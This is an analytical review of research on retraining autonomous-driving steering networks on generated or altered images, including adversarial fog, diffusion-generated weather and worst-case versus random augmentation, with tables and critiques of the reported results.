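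Kim and colleagues conclude that surprise can guide retraining, based on all 23 combinations they tried, 20 of which involved image classifiers. Drawing from the whole scale did best in 13 of the 23. But drawing 100 images at random from the whole scale is the same as ignoring surprise, apart from any images beyond the upper limit. The result therefore suggests that choosing only unsurprising images often does harm, but it does not show that measuring surprise is better than choosing at random.

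### What the fall in error could mean

Kim and colleagues measured the error on the entire set of generated images, including the 100 they had just trained on. This overlap alone cannot explain much of the improvement. If each set had 700 images, as in their coverage experiment, the training images made up a seventh of it, and a network that learned those perfectly but did not improve on the others would still have an error of 0.36 on the images with one rectangle.

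The other 600 images are a weak test, though, because they come from the same generator, with the same kind of alteration, and probably from the same drive. Many of them may show nearly the same view as a training image. Kim and colleagues also report each run's lowest error, apparently over the five epochs. This effectively uses the test images to decide when to stop training, which makes the results look better than they would on new images. They did not test the network trained on images with rectangles on images with altered lighting, or the network trained on altered lighting on images with rectangles. They also did not train a comparison network on 100 unaltered images from the same drive, or on 100 images with randomly placed rectangles.

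Dave-2 hardly failed on the images with several rectangles. Its MSE was 0.0964 on them and 0.09 on the original test images, so its two variants must have caused many of these disagreements. Retraining still lowered the error by more than 40%, which means that something other than repairing failures contributed to the improvement.

The errors also settle at a suspicious level. All twelve averages lie between 0.054 and 0.060, whichever alteration the network trained on and whether its error started at 0.42 or 0.10. These averages are well below the 0.09 error on unaltered images, which is about where the error should have stopped falling if Dave-2 had only learned to ignore the rectangles.

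One possible explanation is that Dave-2 learned to follow the road. However, five passes over a hundred images could well have taught it to output nearly the same small angle every time. On Udacity's training recordings, a network that always predicted zero would have an MSE of about 0.07. If the bends in the test drive were slightly gentler, with steering angles that had a standard deviation of 0.235 instead of 0.27, the same network would score 0.055. This second explanation is a conjecture, but the published numbers do not rule it out. Comparing the retrained networks with a constant prediction would have tested it.

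Even on the most favorable reading, the retrained network was not accurate. An MSE of 0.055 is a root mean squared error of 0.23, more than twice the 0.09 that Du and colleagues reached by training Dave-2 on Udacity's recordings in the usual way. If the angles are steering-wheel angles in radians, as seems likely, the typical error on the images with one rectangle fell from 37 degrees to 13.

The starting network was weak as well. Pei and colleagues report an "accuracy" (1 − MSE) of 99.91%, which implies an MSE of 0.0009. Kim and colleagues report an MSE of 0.09 for what appears to be the same network. The digits match, so one team probably misplaced a factor of 100. The larger figure is more plausible, since an MSE of 0.0009 would make this network three times as accurate as Du and colleagues' best.

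Kim and colleagues report the network's error on the original images before retraining but not after. COINSE's *SADL Experiment Result*, the online supplement to their 2018 paper, has extra figures for other experiments but none for retraining. This is a serious gap, because they trained the network for five more epochs on the 100 altered images alone, and it could have lost some of what it had learned from its original 100,000 or so images.

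### Training on old and new images together

Experiments with classifiers show how much damage this can do. In *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) retrained networks either on newly selected data alone or on that data mixed with the original training data. They used three image datasets and two text datasets, with two networks for each, and retrained 71,280 networks in all. The new image data contained varying shares of rotated, brightened, adversarial or otherwise altered pictures.

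Their smallest selection for the image classifiers was 1% of 10,000 candidates, or about 100 images, as many as Kim and colleagues used. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when all the candidates were altered images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothes, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Classifier | Original images, new data only | Original images, old and new | Altered images, new data only | Altered images, old and new |
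|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | −8.5 | +0.4 | +6.7 | +9.9 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | −13.4 | 0.0 | +24.0 | +21.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-1 | −20.7 | +0.1 | +10.2 | +4.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5 | −19.3 | +0.1 | +14.7 | +12.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | −6.6 | −0.4 | +12.9 | +7.3 |
| CIFAR-10, NiN | −14.3 | −0.6 | +4.9 | +7.9 |

Training only on about 100 altered images lowered every classifier's score on the original images by 7 to 21 points. Adding the old data prevented almost all of this loss, and the average improvement on altered images was only slightly smaller, at 10.6 points instead of 12.2.

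Selecting more images did not solve the problem. When Hu and colleagues retrained on all of the altered candidates and no old data, accuracy on the original images fell by 30 points, averaged over the networks. When they included the old data, it fell by only 0.3 points, and accuracy on the new images rose by 47.8 points, compared with 48.5 without the old data. Across all 550 cases they tested, mixing old and new data gave higher accuracy on the original images in 512. Training on new data alone gave higher accuracy on the new images in only 153.

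A steering network might lose less accuracy, or lose it in a different way, because its errors vary in size. But Kim and colleagues used a riskier procedure than Pei and colleagues, who had kept the 60,000 original digits in the training data. Kim and colleagues also did not publish the measurement that would show whether the network lost accuracy.

### Choosing which failures to add

Hu and colleagues also compared six ways of choosing the new data, this time always mixing it with the old data. Three pick the inputs the classifier is least certain about, one picks inputs that together resemble the whole set of candidates, one uses the distance-based version of surprise adequacy, and one picks at random.

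No method was best for every mixture of ordinary and altered images. The methods based on uncertainty usually did best when at least 80% of the candidates were ordinary, and random selection did when more than 70% were altered. With only altered candidates, random selection came first in 90 of 192 cases, and the next best method came first in 47. Distance-based surprise did not come first for any mixture when the results for the three image datasets are combined.

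Hu and colleagues argue that when most images are unfamiliar to a network, it needs to be retrained on a representative sample of them, which random selection provides. The images on which the network is most uncertain may be unusual even among the altered ones. They propose a method that splits the candidates into familiar and unfamiliar images, then picks the familiar images on which the network is most uncertain and a representative sample of the unfamiliar ones. In their tests it did better than the six existing methods. But like most of the methods they compared, it works only for classifiers, because it relies on classes, which a steering network does not have.

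Someone retraining a steering network on a test generator's output is choosing among candidates that are nearly all altered, and random selection did best in that situation. This fits the Dave-2 results, where the range of surprise made no clear difference.

Surprise scores are also less stable than a selection rule should be. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trained the same digit classifier 100 times and used surprise to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the likelihood-based version scored from 0.88 to 0.96, depending only on chance differences in training. The choice of layer can affect the results even more. Weiss and colleagues advise averaging the scores over several independently trained networks, but Kim and colleagues had only one trained copy of Dave-2.

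Kim and colleagues could not reproduce some of their 2018 retraining results for classifiers in a 2023 study. In 2018, they retrained a digit classifier on 100 adversarial digits of one type, drawn from the full range of likelihood-based surprise, and it reached 92.6% accuracy on digits of that type. When they used distance-based surprise instead, it reached 13.6%, although both methods amount to drawing images at random. In the 2023 study, all three versions of surprise they tried gave 15% to 16% in this test.

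## Retraining on fog generated to mislead the steering network

Tian and colleagues made fog with a fixed Photoshop filter, so it looked the same whichever network they were testing. Two researchers in Hyderabad later trained a program to generate fog, and rewarded it for shifting a steering network's prediction. Networks retrained on this fog became about 90% less sensitive to it, but the researchers tested them only on more fog from the same program.

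### Snow and rain from image generators

*DeepRoad* had already used a generative adversarial network to learn weather from pictures. It trained the system on 1,000 frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain from YouTube, with the rain frames taken from one hour-long video. A generator adds snow or rain to clear images, and a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell the results from real pictures of that weather. The two train against each other until the fakes are hard to spot. This method doesn't require photographs of the same road in both clear and bad weather.

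The metamorphic relation in *DeepRoad* compares a network's prediction on a clear image with its prediction on the altered version, so it does not count errors that the network already makes in clear weather. On Udacity's recordings, the Chauffeur network's prediction changed by more than 10 degrees on 4,839 snowy images and 710 rainy ones.

The steering prediction of Autumn, another Udacity network, changed by more than 10 degrees on 5,279 rainy images, and all of those changes exceeded 40 degrees. Autumn steers by optical flow, the apparent motion between consecutive images. DeepRoad redraws each image separately, so raindrops that flicker from frame to frame may look like motion. Some of these failures may therefore come from the generator rather than the weather.

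DeepRoad's designers cite earlier reports that retraining on such images helps, but they did not retrain any network themselves.

### What the fog generator's loss rewards

Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, started from CycleGAN, a system with two generators. One, $\phi_{AB}$, adds fog to clear images, and the other, $\phi_{BA}$, removes it. They added a term that rewards the first generator for misleading a steering network N:

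$$L_{total} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{CycleGAN} + \alpha\,\bigl(\theta - |N(\phi_{AB}(x)) - N(x)|\bigr)$$

Training lowers this total. Each part of it discourages a different kind of bad image:

- The realism loss, part of $L_{CycleGAN}$, is high when a discriminator can tell generated fog from real fog. Without it, the generator could mislead the network with any kind of noise.
- The cycle loss, also part of $L_{CycleGAN}$, compares the original image with a copy that has had fog added and then removed. If the generator replaced the road with a different foggy road, the second generator could not restore the original.
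- The identity loss, a smaller part of $L_{CycleGAN}$, penalises the fog generator for changing an image that is already foggy. This discourages changes of colour that have nothing to do with fog.
- The last term falls as the network's predictions on the clear and foggy images move apart. Without it, the system would produce ordinary fog, whatever its effect on steering.

The weight α sets how much realism the generator can give up to mislead the network. Machiraju and Balasubramanian used 0.2. Suppose ordinary fog shifts the prediction by 0.05 radians and misleading fog shifts it by 0.65. The extra 0.6 radians lower the total loss by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the total still falls if $L_{CycleGAN}$ rises by less than 0.12/0.8 = 0.15. With α at 0.5, $L_{CycleGAN}$ could rise by up to 0.6 for the same shift. In their trials, this setting ruined the images.

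Machiraju and Balasubramanian describe θ as the minimum shift they want and set it to 0.5 radians, or about 30 degrees. But θ is a constant, so changing it changes the loss by the same amount for every image and doesn't affect what the generator learns. The formula also keeps rewarding larger shifts after the prediction has moved by θ. Replacing the term with max(0, θ − shift) would remove the reward at that point. They report that setting θ to 0 spoiled the images while 0.5 and 1 worked well. If they trained with the formula as printed, those differences must come from chance or from when they stopped training.

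Ten people judged the results, and on average 48% of them found the misleading fog realistic enough when compared with photographs of real fog. They were not asked which way the road turned, although the experiment assumes that fog leaves the correct steering angle unchanged. The cycle loss gives some protection against fog that hides a bend, because a bend that has vanished completely is hard to restore. However, a network may be able to restore a bend from traces too faint for a driver to see.

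Searching within realistic weather is a more cautious way to find misleading images. In *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions* (2021), Li, Pan and colleagues trained a generator only on real weather and then left it unchanged. A list of numbers given to the generator sets the style of the weather, such as the amount of rain and the light. Their program, TACTIC, searches for styles that cause large steering shifts and activate neurons in unusual ways. They applied four styles to each of 5,614 images and tested a version of Dave-2. With the rain styles that TACTIC found, the predicted steering angle moved by more than 10 degrees on 9,795 of the 22,456 resulting images, compared with 1,485 for random rain styles. They left retraining on these images to future work.

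### How far the predictions moved

Machiraju and Balasubramanian attacked two steering networks: AutoPilot, a relative of Dave-2 with an extra convolutional layer, and a network from the driving-software company Comma AI. Both learned from a public recording by the developer Sully Chen, with steering-wheel angles in radians. On clear test images their MSEs were 0.0448 and 0.0551, which correspond to typical errors of 12 and 13 degrees.

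The fog generator trained on about 3,700 frames from Chen's recording (every twelfth one) and a similar number of photographs from Foggy Zurich, a collection of real fog scenes. Udacity's recordings were excluded because many of the images have hazy or overexposed areas.

They state that their fog shifts predictions by an average of nearly 1 radian, or about 60 degrees. This figure compares predictions on misleading fog with those on plain CycleGAN fog, not on clear images. The average was 1.09 radians for AutoPilot and 0.76 for Comma AI. When they replaced CycleGAN with a similar system, DistanceGAN, the averages were 1.31 and 0.58.

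In the retraining experiment, the original networks' predictions shifted more, by 1.81 radians for AutoPilot and 1.88 for Comma AI, apparently measured from the clear images. If so, and if the test images were the same, plain fog must also have had a large effect. The shift from clear to misleading fog cannot exceed the shift from clear to plain fog plus the shift from plain to misleading fog. On average, plain fog would therefore have moved AutoPilot's prediction by at least 1.81 − 1.09 = 0.72 radians (41 degrees) and Comma AI's by at least 1.12 radians (64 degrees). For Comma AI, at least, most of the shift would then have occurred without any reward for misleading the network.

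### Retraining on the misleading fog

For the retraining experiment, Machiraju and Balasubramanian made foggy versions of the training images and trained both networks on them. They then tested the networks on foggy versions of the test images.

| Network | Training images | Average shift (radians) | In degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPilot | Clear | 1.81 ± 1.03 | 104 |
| AutoPilot | Foggy | 0.17 ± 0.4 | 10 |
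| Comma AI | Clear | 1.88 ± 0.84 | 108 |
| Comma AI | Foggy | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 11 |

The average shift fell by 91% for AutoPilot and 89% for Comma AI. But Comma AI's prediction still moved a long way on at least one image, if the figures after the ± sign are standard deviations over the test images. In that case, its average squared shift after retraining was 0.2² + 0.7² = 0.53. The largest shift must be at least the average squared shift divided by the average shift, which is 0.53 / 0.2 = 2.65 radians, or about 150 degrees. Rounding in the reported figures could lower this minimum to about 110 degrees.

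A small shift also doesn't mean that the network steers correctly. Machiraju and Balasubramanian do not report the retrained networks' error against the driver's angles, in fog or on clear images. The error on clear images matters especially because they seem to have retrained the networks on foggy images alone, the procedure that did so much harm to Hu and colleagues' classifiers.

The experiment shows resistance only to one generator's fog. The tests did not include real fog, rain, snow or darkness. The Foggy Zurich dataset could not have been used to test steering in real fog, because it was made for recognising what is in a scene and has no steering angles. But Machiraju and Balasubramanian had trained both CycleGAN and DistanceGAN to mislead each network, so they could have retrained a network on fog from one and tested it on fog from the other.

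Even that resistance may be temporary, because the generator had learned to mislead the original networks and nobody trained a new one against the retrained networks. Worst-case training would have kept searching for misleading fog as the network changed.

They also did not retrain a network on plain CycleGAN fog for comparison. Plain fog probably already had a large effect on both networks, so retraining on it might have provided much of the same protection without the added loss term.

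### Diffusion images and a simulator's own fog

Newer studies use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears, usually guided by a text description. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, used them to redraw images from Udacity's driving simulator as deserts, forests, dust storms and other settings. They took more care over labels than Machiraju and Balasubramanian. Their program compares the outline of the road in the original and redrawn images and discards the new image if the two outlines differ too much. When people checked a sample, the program had wrongly accepted only 3% of the images. They also left out snow and rain, because a slippery road can change how a car should steer.

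They fine-tuned four steering networks, including Dave-2, on the original and redrawn images together. In closed-loop tests in the simulator's own weather, the retrained networks left the lane or crashed 35.2% less often on average, and up to 81.7% less often in fog. The simulator draws its fog without a diffusion model, so the improvement carried over to images from a different source. The Hyderabad experiment did not test this.

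These percentages may be based on few failures. Before retraining, the four networks had failed only 31 times in the simulator's weather, so a 35% reduction would be about eleven failures if the later tests were the same size. The networks also trained for up to 50 more epochs, and Baresi and colleagues report no comparison network that trained for as long on the original images alone.

### Tests in real rain and fog

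As of the end of 2026, no published study appears to have retrained a steering network on weather images from a diffusion model and then tested it in real bad weather. The closest experiments use planners, which predict the car's path over the next few seconds instead of a steering angle.

In *Drive&Gen*, Wang, Yang and colleagues at Waymo (2025) fine-tuned a planner on a million generated video clips and then on real ones. They trained a comparison planner for the same number of steps on real clips only. The table gives the average distance between the planned and actual paths over five seconds, presumably in metres.

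| Real test clips | Before fine-tuning | Real clips only | Generated and real clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 0.7548 | 0.7469 | 0.7333 |
| Rain | 0.8536 | 0.8482 | 0.8382 |
| Night | 0.7372 | 0.7328 | 0.7101 |

In rain, adding the generated clips lowered the error by 1.2%, or about a centimetre, compared with fine-tuning on real clips alone. The improvement over all conditions was 1.8%. The generator can turn a dry scene into a wet one, but Wang and colleagues kept the original clips' weather and time of day for this experiment. The result is therefore evidence for adding generated video in general, but provides little evidence about adding generated rain.

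*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), from Nvidia, used a video generator to remake real clips in seven kinds of weather. Adding the remade clips to 135,000 real ones lowered a planner's error on other real clips from 1.026 to as low as 0.976. The paper doesn't break down the planner results by weather, so they don't show whether the improvement came in rain and fog or mostly in ordinary conditions.

A network that detects lane markings, however, has separate results for real rain and fog, and a comparison with a network trained using ordinary data augmentation, on images altered by simple filters that imitate rain, fog and night. The scores below combine the share of markings the network found with the share of its detections that were right, and a perfect score is 1. Each score is the better result from two mixing ratios.

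| Training data | Real rain | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 real clips | 0.458 | 0.524 |
| With filtered images | 0.483 | 0.551 |
| With generated video | 0.506 | 0.573 |

The filters produced slightly more than half the improvement that the generator did. They did less well on a smaller set of 504 training clips from Waymo, where the score in extreme weather was 0.378 without added images. With filters, the score rose to 0.389 or fell to 0.369, depending on the mixing ratio. With generated video, it rose to 0.417 or 0.404.

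## Worst-case training against ordinary augmentation on real driving data

None of the experiments so far compares training a steering network on the images it handles worst with training it on randomly altered images. The closest comparison comes from research on robust training, which has developed largely apart from software testing. In *AutoJoin*, Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues (2022) trained Dave-2 on two recordings of real driving, using some methods that alter the images at random and others that search for the alterations that cause the largest errors. Searching for the worst case usually raised accuracy by a point or two, but their own method, which alters images at random, did best.

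None of these methods uses neuron coverage. The worst-case methods differ from retraining on failures in that they train on the worst image they find, even if the network handles it fairly well.

### How each method picks its images

AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, designed for image classifiers, blends several altered copies of an image into one:

1. Make three copies of the image. Apply one to three randomly chosen alterations to each, such as a rotation or a reduction in the number of colours.
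2. Average the three copies, using random weights.
3. Average the result with the original image, again using random weights.
4. Do all this twice, and train the classifier to give similar answers on the original and the two blends.

Blending keeps the images recognisable, but it also weakens the changes made to them. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100, and the three copies change it to 40, 160 and 220. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their average is 112. Mixing that average equally with the original gives 106, a change of only 6, although every copy changed the brightness by at least 60.

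AugMix doesn't transfer directly to steering. Its fourth step compares class probabilities, which a network that predicts a steering angle doesn't output, and its rotations and sideways shifts change the correct angle. Villarreal and colleagues do not describe how they adapted it.

*AugMax* (2021) proposes a worst-case version. It still picks the alterations at random, but then searches for the blend that the network handles worst.

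*MaxUp* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2021) is a simpler form of worst-case training. It makes m randomly altered copies of each image, runs the network on all of them, and trains only on the copy with the largest error, so the search for the worst case is limited to m random tries.

If four altered copies of an image have squared errors of 2, 5, 3 and 10, MaxUp trains on the last one, while ordinary augmentation weights all four equally. With only one copy (m = 1), the two methods are the same. Gong and colleagues show that, for small alterations, taking the maximum adds a penalty on how steeply the error changes as the image changes. If the alteration is random noise, the penalty grows roughly with √(log m), so going from 4 copies to 16 increases it by only about 41%.

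Shen, Zheng and colleagues, in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering* (2021), designed their method for steering networks. They start from nine basic alterations: blur, noise, lens distortion, and changes to red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. A colour change of strength α moves a pixel's value v towards a limit b:

$$v' = \alpha b + (1-\alpha)v$$

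Each colour value can go up or down, which makes fifteen alterations in all. Training then works as follows:

1. Make altered copies of the whole dataset, at five strengths for each of the fifteen alterations.
2. Test the current network on all 75 copies. For each of the nine basic alterations, pick the copy on which it is least accurate.
3. Add those nine copies to the original data and train for a few epochs.
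4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a time limit or a target accuracy.
5. Fine-tune on the original images alone, and stop early if overall accuracy on original and altered images starts to fall.

This search can pick images the network can learn very little from. At a strength of 1, the formula gives every pixel the same value, so the darkest brightness setting produces an almost black image. A network will probably do badly on such an image however long it trains.

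AutoJoin uses the same fifteen alterations but does not test the network to choose among them:

1. Give each training image one alteration, working through all fifteen in shuffled order. Choose its strength at random between 0 and a limit c.
2. Pass the image through the first seven layers of Dave-2.
3. From the resulting features, predict the steering angle with the last two layers. At the same time, try to reconstruct the clean image with a decoder, a small extra network of five layers.
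4. Adjust the weights to reduce both the steering error and the reconstruction error.
5. Start with c at 0, and raise it by 0.1 after each epoch in which the loss falls, up to 1.
6. Remove the decoder after training.

The decoder is included because it can redraw the clean image only from features that keep information about the road and lose most of the alteration.

### Mean accuracy and mean absolute error

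Shen and colleagues, and later Villarreal and colleagues, score networks by mean accuracy. They count the share of predictions that fall within 1.5 degrees of the driver's angle, then within 3, 7.5, 15, 30 and 75 degrees, and average the six shares:

$$\mathrm{MA} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\tau}\frac{\#\{i : |\hat{y}_i - y_i| < \tau\}}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat{y}_i - y_i|$$

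The second measure, the mean absolute error (MAE), is the average size of the error in degrees. The limits only make sense for steering wheel angles, since a car's front wheels cannot turn by 75 degrees.

Suppose a network is off by 1°, 5° and 20° on three images. The first prediction is within all six limits, the second within four and the third within two, so the mean accuracy is 12/18, or 67%. The MAE is 8.7°. If the last error were 70° instead of 20°, the mean accuracy would fall only to 61%, while the MAE would nearly triple, to 25.3°. Mean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to rare but very large errors, which matter most for safety.

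### Results for Dave-2

The test images come in four groups. The first is unaltered. In the second, each image has one of the fifteen alterations used in training. The third uses six fixed combinations of these alterations, and the fourth uses seven effects that AutoJoin never trains on, including fog, snow and motion blur.

The first two tables below give mean accuracy in percent, and the third gives the MAE. The random-alterations row comes from a later version of the paper, in which Villarreal and colleagues added a network trained without a decoder on all fifteen alterations at random strengths. "Shen" is Shen and colleagues' method. The first table is for SullyChen, the recording by Sully Chen that Machiraju and Balasubramanian used for their fog experiment.

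| Training (SullyChen) | Clean | Single | Combined | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 86.19 | 66.19 | 38.50 | 67.38 |
| Random alterations | 78.21 | 74.91 | 61.54 | 71.98 |
| AugMix | 86.24 | 79.46 | 49.94 | 74.73 |
| AugMax | 85.31 | 81.23 | 51.50 | 76.45 |
| MaxUp | 79.15 | 77.40 | 61.72 | 73.46 |
| Shen | 87.35 | 84.71 | 53.74 | 78.49 |
| AutoJoin | 89.46 | 86.90 | 64.67 | 81.86 |

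The second is for A2D2, a set of recordings from the carmaker Audi.

| Training (A2D2) | Clean | Single | Combined | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 78.00 | 61.51 | 43.05 | 59.41 |
| Random alterations | 77.95 | 77.31 | 72.45 | 74.04 |
| AugMix | 78.04 | 73.94 | 58.22 | 71.54 |
| AugMax | 77.21 | 75.14 | 60.81 | 72.74 |
| MaxUp | 78.93 | 78.36 | 71.56 | 76.78 |
| Shen | 80.50 | 78.84 | 67.40 | 75.30 |
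| AutoJoin | 84.70 | 83.70 | 79.12 | 80.31 |

The third table gives the MAE in degrees, with the figure for SullyChen before the slash and the one for A2D2 after it.

| Training (MAE) | Clean | Single | Combined | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 3.35 / 8.07 | 11.33 / 21.42 | 25.03 / 28.55 | 10.94 / 26.72 |
| Random alterations | 4.73 / 8.33 | 5.97 / 8.64 | 11.93 / 10.39 | 7.24 / 10.49 |
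| AugMix | 3.21 / 8.16 | 5.21 / 10.02 | 17.24 / 20.66 | 7.10 / 11.44 |
| AugMax | 3.43 / 8.79 | 4.58 / 10.43 | 17.25 / 23.87 | 6.35 / 11.87 |
| MaxUp | 4.40 / 8.17 | 5.01 / 8.42 | 12.21 / 13.22 | 6.71 / 9.24 |
| Shen | 3.08 / 7.74 | 3.76 / 8.32 | 16.27 / 15.06 | 6.01 / 9.99 |
| AutoJoin | 2.86 / 6.79 | 3.53 / 7.07 | 11.21 / 8.58 | 5.12 / 8.23 |

AutoJoin performs best in every column. On altered test images, every other method also beats training on clean images alone, so some training on alterations helps, including on effects that AutoJoin never trained on.

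Shen and colleagues' worst-case method has higher mean accuracy than AugMix in all eight columns. MaxUp, also a worst-case method, beats AugMix in all four columns on A2D2, but on SullyChen it does so only on combined alterations, where it leads by almost 12 points. AugMix may trail there because its blends are too mild to prepare a network for six or more strong alterations at once.

AutoJoin's headline claim is an improvement of up to 300% on clean images. This figure compares two gains over the network trained on clean images: 3.3 points for AutoJoin on SullyChen and 1.2 points for Shen and colleagues' method.

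### What looking for the worst case adds

Three pairs of networks isolate the effect of the search better than AugMix and MaxUp, which also alter images differently from each other. The first is AugMix and AugMax, which adds a search for the worst blend. The second is the network trained on random alterations and MaxUp. They match closely if both draw on the same fifteen alterations, but Villarreal and colleagues don't say whether they do. The third comes from Shen and colleagues' experiments on SullyChen, where they trained one network on all the altered datasets together and another on the worst ones in each round. The table shows how many points of mean accuracy the worst-case version in each pair gained or lost compared with the other.

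| Pair | Clean | Single | Combined | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMax against AugMix, SullyChen | −0.9 | +1.8 | +1.6 | +1.7 |
| AugMax against AugMix, A2D2 | −0.8 | +1.2 | +2.6 | +1.2 |
| MaxUp against random, SullyChen | +0.9 | +2.5 | +0.2 | +1.5 |
| MaxUp against random, A2D2 | +1.0 | +1.1 | −0.9 | +2.7 |
| Worst datasets against all datasets, SullyChen | +1.4 | +0.8 | +5.8 | +1.1 |

On unseen alterations, the search gained 1.1 to 2.7 points over random augmentation in all five comparisons. The benefit is small but fairly consistent, and it is the best evidence available that training on hard examples improves a steering network more than training on random ones.

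On all three kinds of altered image in A2D2, AugMax has higher mean accuracy than AugMix but also a larger mean absolute error (MAE). On combined alterations, its MAE is 23.87°, against 20.66° for AugMix. More of AugMax's predictions are close to the driver's angle, but the rest must be further off on average than AugMix's.

The last row leaves out one part of Shen and colleagues' method, an extra input channel that describes how quickly brightness varies across the image. They added it to help with blur and noise. It raised the improvement on unseen alterations from 9.1 points to 13.8, a gain about four times as large as the gain from choosing the worst datasets. The full method's lead over other methods therefore comes more from the extra channel than from the search for the worst datasets.

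### The cost in clean accuracy

MaxUp lowered accuracy on clean SullyChen images from 86.19% to 79.15% and raised the average error from 3.35° to 4.40°. Gong and colleagues designed the method mainly to improve accuracy on clean images, and in their tests it raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from 78.6% to 78.9% on the ImageNet collection of photographs.

The network trained on random alterations lost even more than the one trained on hard images found by search, falling to 78.21%. The loss seems to come from training on strong alterations of this particular recording, whether or not they were chosen as the worst ones, since neither network lost more than a tenth of a point on A2D2. Du and colleagues had similar trouble when they trained Dave-2 on strongly altered images from Udacity.

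Shen and colleagues trained a network on all the altered datasets together, and it lost only 0.4 points on clean SullyChen images. The training data still included the original images, which also protected Hu and colleagues' classifiers. But each epoch also had far more images, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two kept the loss small.

Fine-tuning on clean images at the end of training can recover part of the accuracy lost on such images. On about 110,000 images from Honda's recordings, Shen and colleagues' Dave-2 network before fine-tuning was 7.4 points less accurate on clean images than a network trained only on clean images. Fine-tuning reduced the gap to 2.6 points and slightly raised accuracy on unseen alterations.

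### The decoder and the sampling

Villarreal and colleagues also trained versions of AutoJoin with parts removed. The table shows the mean accuracy of these versions on SullyChen, along with that of the network trained on random alterations.

| Version | Clean | Single | Combined | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJoin | 89.46 | 86.90 | 64.67 | 81.86 |
| No decoder | 88.30 | 85.75 | 62.96 | 81.09 |
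| Decoder, but Shen's five strengths | 86.43 | 83.19 | 61.97 | 78.51 |
| Random alterations only | 78.21 | 74.91 | 61.54 | 71.98 |

The decoder is the most distinctive part of AutoJoin, but removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points on unseen alterations and by less than 2 points in any column. Without it, AutoJoin still had higher mean accuracy than Shen and colleagues' method on all four kinds of image.

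The sampling mattered more. In the third row, the program still picks alterations at random, but it uses only the five strengths that Shen and colleagues chose, without ensuring that all fifteen alterations appear equally often. This lowered accuracy on unseen alterations by 3.4 points. The same change lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on A2D2. On Honda's recordings, with a ResNet-50 in place of Dave-2, it lowered accuracy on unseen alterations by about 1 point and slightly raised accuracy on clean images and single alterations.

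This third version also helps test worst-case training, because it picks at random from the same strengths that Shen and colleagues' method searches for the worst. On unseen SullyChen images the two score almost the same, at 78.51% and 78.49%. On A2D2 the random version scores higher, with 79.01% against 75.30%. If the decoder helps as little on A2D2 as on SullyChen, it may account for about a point of this lead, but not all of it. The random version also needed less training. All the networks trained for 500 epochs, but each epoch of Shen and colleagues' method covers ten datasets, the original and nine altered copies. On Honda's recordings, that method took 759 seconds per epoch, excluding the time spent choosing the worst datasets, compared with 109 for AutoJoin.

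The gap between the second and fourth rows is the most puzzling result. Both networks trained on the same fifteen alterations at random strengths without a decoder, yet one scored 9 points higher on unseen alterations and 10 points higher on clean images. The only difference that Villarreal and colleagues describe is that AutoJoin starts with clean images and raises the strength gradually. This may well help, since a network that has already learned to follow the road can then learn to ignore the alterations. But the strength limit can reach its maximum after only ten or so of the 500 epochs, so a 10-point gain from this alone would be surprising. Some other difference in training, such as the loss function, may be involved.

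On unseen alterations, this gap is more than three times the largest gain from searching for the worst case. "Random sampling" therefore covers methods of very different quality. On unseen SullyChen images, AugMix and all three worst-case methods did better than plain random alterations but worse than random alterations with a gradual start. Nobody has tried picking the worst of several altered copies while raising the strength gradually, which would show whether the search still helps a well-trained network.

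### How new the unseen alterations are

The unseen effects come from ImageNet-C, a standard set of artificial distortions for testing image classifiers. Villarreal and colleagues list fog, snow, rain, frost, motion blur, zoom blur and compression, each at five strengths. Shen and colleagues' list has pixelation instead of rain.

Some of these effects resemble the training alterations. Training on ordinary blur gives a network some preparation for motion blur and zoom blur. A uniform haze moves every pixel towards white or grey, and the training formula does the same to one colour value at a time. Shen and colleagues chose their nine alterations because they expected a network trained on simple alterations to cope with complex ones made up of similar changes. They suggest that snow and frost can be imitated with drops of water, blur and whitening. Frost and compression are probably the least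 like the training alterations, but neither team breaks the unseen score down by effect in its main results.

Hendrycks and colleagues were stricter when they tested AugMix on classifiers. They excluded changes in contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness from training because ImageNet-C contains similar distortions, and they used no noise or blur. This mattered because earlier experiments had found that networks tend to memorise the particular distortions they train on. Even so, AugMix reduced the average error of four classifiers on distorted images from 29.0% to 12.5%. This is strong evidence that random alterations can prepare a classifier for quite different ones, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true of steering networks.

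Shen and colleagues measure transfer with a "generalization ratio", the accuracy on unseen alterations divided by the accuracy on those used in training, and treat a ratio of 1 as perfect transfer. Their network scored 82.91% on unseen alterations and 88.36% on the ones used in training, a ratio of 0.94. But the ratio mostly reflects how hard the two sets of images are, so a network that has never trained on any alteration can do just as well. In Villarreal and colleagues' tests, the network trained only on clean images scored 67.38% and 66.19%, a ratio of 1.02.

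Comparing the improvements is more informative. Shen and colleagues' network gained 23.9 points on the alterations it trained on and 13.8 on unseen ones, so 58% of the gain carried over. AutoJoin gained 20.7 and 14.5 points on SullyChen, so 70% carried over.

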